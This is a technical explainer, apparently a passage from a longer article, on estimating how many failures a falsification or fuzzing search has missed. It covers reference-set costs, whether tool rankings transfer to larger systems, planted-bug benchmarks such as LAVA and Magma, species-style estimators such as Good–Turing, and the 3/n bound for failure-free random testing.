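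Limiting the weights also allows finite-sample guarantees. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with such guarantees and discusses standard tools for deriving them, such as Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 samples and weights of up to 10, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true failure probability is at most 12 percentage points above the estimate. That bound holds even if the proposal has missed a kind of failure, but it is far too loose for failures as rare as those in the gust example.

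## What a recall score says about larger systems

A recall score applies only to the system it was measured on. Most systems in practical use are too large for engineers to build a reference set, so they need indirect evidence about what a search has missed.

### Why reference sets don't scale

In the parking study, 25 values for each of three parameters gave 15,625 runs, which took 43 hours. With six parameters, the same resolution would require 25^6 runs, or about 244 million, and take about 77 years at the same speed. A thousand computers could finish in 28 days, but adding a seventh parameter would raise that to nearly two years.

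A coarser grid with ten values per parameter would need only a million runs, or about 115 days on one computer, but the gaps between points would be almost three times as wide. Sorokin and colleagues say that a reference set is probably infeasible for larger systems, so they don't propose their coverage measure, CID, for general use.

Random sampling doesn't need a grid, but extra parameters still make narrow regions harder to hit. By the 3/v rule, sampling at the parking study's speed would take about 8 hours with three parameters, and about 11 months with six, to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that spans a tenth of every parameter's range.

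### Do rankings carry over?

A falsifier that beats its rivals on many small systems may also beat them on a large one. Results from the ARCH-COMP 2025 competition give this some support. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists the best competition tool for each of 21 requirements. FReaK, which fits a linear model to the system and searches that model, came first on 20. But this ranking measures how reliably and quickly each tool finds a first failure, so it is not direct evidence about recall.

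Their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model to propose inputs, ranks much less consistently. It came first or joint first on 14 requirements. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, it found a failure on its first simulation in all ten runs, while random sampling never found one. On another requirement for the same benchmark, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average, but LLM-Falsifier succeeded only once. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools. The lower limit doesn't explain its poor result, because random sampling that needs 39 simulations on average would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time.

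The language model's advantage depends partly on the information in its prompt. On the car-speed requirement AT1, a smaller model needed an average of 25 simulations when the prompt only numbered the inputs, but 1.4 when the prompt named them throttle and brake and included the speed limit. A ranking from benchmarks with informative input names may not hold for a system whose inputs are hundreds of unnamed sensor errors.

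Researchers have studied this problem more directly with fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to ordinary software to make it crash. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, compared how much code four fuzzers covered in 11 programs. LibFuzzer ranked higher on smaller programs and AFL++ on larger ones. This kind of change makes a ranking from small systems unreliable for larger ones.

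The starting inputs also affected which fuzzer did better. On one program, the fuzzer AFL had an 85% chance of beating LibFuzzer when both started from inputs that LibFuzzer had generated, but less than a 1% chance when they started from inputs that AFL had generated.

The ranking of testing methods can change even on the same system. An earlier study had found that MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning method, was better than random testing at finding failures in TransFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on how the software detected collisions. In a left-turn scenario, random testing found 5.5 violations per run with the default setting and 15.35 with the simulator's collision sensors on. MORLOT found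 16.35. With the sensors on, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many of the six requirements they made the car violate. Giamattei and colleagues then built a different reinforcement-learning agent, which did beat random testing.

The ranking of falsifiers also depends on how rare failures are, as the contrast between the parking study and the lunar lander shows. A comparison on a small system where 4% of conditions fail is therefore poor evidence of how falsifiers would rank on a large system where one in a million fails.

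Wolff and colleagues suggest modelling how each fuzzer's rank changes with the properties of the benchmark. An engineer could do the same for falsifiers by ranking them on a family of small closed loops that differ in failure rate and in the number of variables and islands. If the ranking reverses within the family, there is little reason to trust it on a larger system. If the ranking stays the same, it is more credible, but the larger system is still outside the tested range.

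### Planting known failures

Another option is to add known failures to the large system and count how many the search finds. Fuzzing researchers have done this for years. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes LAVA-M, a popular benchmark made from four small programs. A tool called LAVA planted a few dozen bugs in each of three programs and more than 2,000 in the fourth. LAVA finds parts of a sample input that the program barely uses, then adds code that crashes the program when those parts hold a particular value.

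Planted bugs can be much easier to find than natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. In the 16 targets that came from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%. No fuzzer found any of the 50 known natural bugs in the targets.

The main reason may be where the bugs were planted. LAVA places each bug on a path that the program takes with a sample input, to be sure that the bug can be triggered, and fuzzers explore the code near such paths first. Tools that plant bugs elsewhere may create some that no input can trigger. This may be true of some of the 150 planted bugs that the fuzzers missed, since 96 of them were in one target whose bugs came without inputs that trigger them.

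Fuzzer developers can also tailor their tools to planted bugs. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites evidence that the bugs LAVA plants encourage this and differ from real vulnerabilities.

Reusing real bugs avoids some of these problems. *Magma* (2020) took 118 bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back into recent versions of seven programs. A small check beside each bug records when a run reaches the faulty code and when it meets the conditions that trigger the bug. In *The Impact of Magma* (2026), Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues tested three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated version with 127 bugs. AFL++ triggered 40 (31%), Honggfuzz 28 (22%) and libFuzzer 10 (8%). Together they reached the faulty code of 77 bugs but triggered only 43.

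A set of real bugs is also biased, because it includes only bugs that someone has found. Bundt and colleagues warn that such a set may favour tools similar to those that found the bugs. A fuzzer's recall on known bugs could therefore be higher than its recall on undiscovered bugs.

These benchmarks all test ordinary software. To imitate LAVA with a learned controller, an engineer could add a defect like the spike near 0.52 to the controller's commands in a small part of the state space. Restoring a failure that retraining had removed would be closer to Magma. An engineer could also recreate a natural cause of failure, for example by painting a marking on a simulated runway like the one that misled the taxiing aircraft.

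For each planted failure, one run must show that the failure can happen, and the original controller must pass from the same condition, which shows that the planted defect caused the failure. Counting defects is also safer than measuring the volume of failing conditions. In the spike example, a single defect created five islands and many slivers, and on a large system nobody could be sure of finding all such regions.

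The number of planted failures limits the precision of a recall score. If a search finds all ten of ten independently planted failures, the engineer can be 95% confident only that its recall is above 74%, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. This bound applies to natural failures only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones.

### Estimating what remains from repeated finds

Ecologists use how often a survey recorded each species to estimate how many species it missed. If many species appeared only once, there are probably more to discover. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to software testing, with program behaviours in place of species.

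The simplest estimator is Good–Turing. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n runs, then

estimated chance that the next run reveals a new kind = f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose we remove one run at random and treat it as the next run. It shows a new kind only if no other run has shown that kind. When each run shows one kind, this is true of f₁ of the n runs.

We can test the formula on the spike example because its regions are known. If we ignore the slivers and treat each region as a kind of failure, then on average 1,000 random starting states hit 1.2 islands exactly once. The formula's average estimate is 0.12%, which matches the true average chance that the next run finds a new region. The search finds 292 failures on average, so regions it has not yet hit account for about 1.2/292, or 0.4%, of the failure probability. With random sampling, an engineer can estimate this share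 without a reference set.

The estimate from a single search can still be misleading. In about 24% of such searches, no island gets exactly one hit, so the estimate is zero, although at least one island almost always remains unfound. Many regions can also remain unfound even when their combined probability is small. On average, the search misses 3.2 of the five islands.

Other methods estimate the number of missing kinds. One of them, Chao2, uses approximately f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With the average counts from the spike example, 1.2 and 0.41, it gives about 1.8 missing islands, a little over half the true number. Such estimates also tend to be too low in fuzzing, according to Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*.

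Capture–recapture estimates the total number of kinds of failure from the overlap between two searches. If one search finds 12 kinds, another finds 10, and 8 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The searches have found 14 different kinds, so one is probably missing. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every kind is equally easy to find. Two optimisers that follow the same robustness score would tend to find the same failures, which would make the estimate too low.

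When a search finds no failures, and so has no kinds of failure to count, *STADS* counts other behaviours, such as the parts of the code that each run executes. For a controller, these could be the regions of the state space that each run visits. Very small regions would make almost every run look new, while very large ones would make the search look complete too soon.

A single run can also show many new behaviours. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the first run executes 23 parts of a program. The Good–Turing estimate is then 23/1, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimator instead counts the runs that contain at least one behaviour seen only once. In tests on eight programs with random fuzzing, its median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's.

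### Why adaptive search breaks the estimates

Good–Turing assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. An adaptive search violates this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose later runs. Once it finds a failure, it often tests similar conditions, so the failures already found soon appear many times and f₁ falls to zero.

The optimiser in the cruise-control example found 160 failures in the large region and none in the island. No region has exactly one find, so the Good–Turing estimate of the share of failures in unseen regions is zero, although the island contains 10% of the failing states.

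Fuzzers that learn from earlier runs have the same problem. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that remains. An engineer who relies on them might stop a test that would have to be many times longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing still have large errors. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of discovering new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The best of the other two overestimated it by a factor of about 33 on average. Underestimating is more dangerous because it can end a test too early, while overestimating wastes testing time.

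A system with a known answer can show how large these errors are. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to generate large programs whose reachable code they know, then check whether the true total falls within each estimator's 90% confidence interval. Attanayake and colleagues plan to use similar programs to test a proposed rule that estimates become reliable once f₁ equals f₂. Both papers are study plans without results yet.

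The same test would work on a small closed loop with a stored grid:

1. Run the search with many random seeds and record which region each failure belongs to.
2. At several budgets, estimate the share of the failure probability in regions the search has not hit.
3. Compare each estimate with the true share from the reference set.
4. Repeat the test with independent random sampling, for which Good–Turing should be nearly right on average.

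A large error in the last step would point to a mistake in the set-up. If the estimator works for random sampling but fails for the adaptive search, the engineer shouldn't use it with that search on a larger system. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the search may behave differently on the larger system.

Liyanage and colleagues also propose a check that needs no reference set. Their estimators group fuzzing runs into time intervals, and the estimated total should stay about the same whether the intervals are, for example, 15 or 60 minutes long. An engineer could run this check on the large system itself, although both estimates could be wrong even if they agree.

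### What a search without failures proves

If n independent runs drawn from the operating distribution all pass, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, however many parameters the system has. At the parking study's speed, 43 hours of random tests without a failure would show that the probability is below about 0.02%. Showing that it is below one in 10 million would take 30 million runs without a failure, or more than nine years.

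The bound applies only to the simulator and the distribution used in the test. If real gusts are stronger than the simulated ones, the true failure probability could be much higher.

An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no such bound by itself, because its chance of missing a region also depends on where earlier scores steer it, which nobody knows for a new system. A search stuck in a safe local minimum could run 10,000 simulations without approaching the failures elsewhere.

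Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' results show how wrong the 3/n rule can be for an adaptive search. They ran the smaller language model ten times with each of four prompts on the neural-network requirement where random sampling always found a failure. The model found no failures in the 40 runs, which totaled about 4,000 simulations. If these were treated as random tests, the rule would put the failure probability below 0.075%. Random sampling needed 39 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that about 2.6% of inputs fail, roughly 35 times that limit. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two methods may have used different input formats.

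An engineer can still get a valid bound on the failure probability by reserving some simulations for random tests. Suppose 9,000 simulations go to an adaptive search and 1,000 to independent draws from the operating distribution, with the split fixed in advance. If all 10,000 pass, the random tests put the failure probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The adaptive runs may be more likely to find a rare failure, but they don't tighten that bound.
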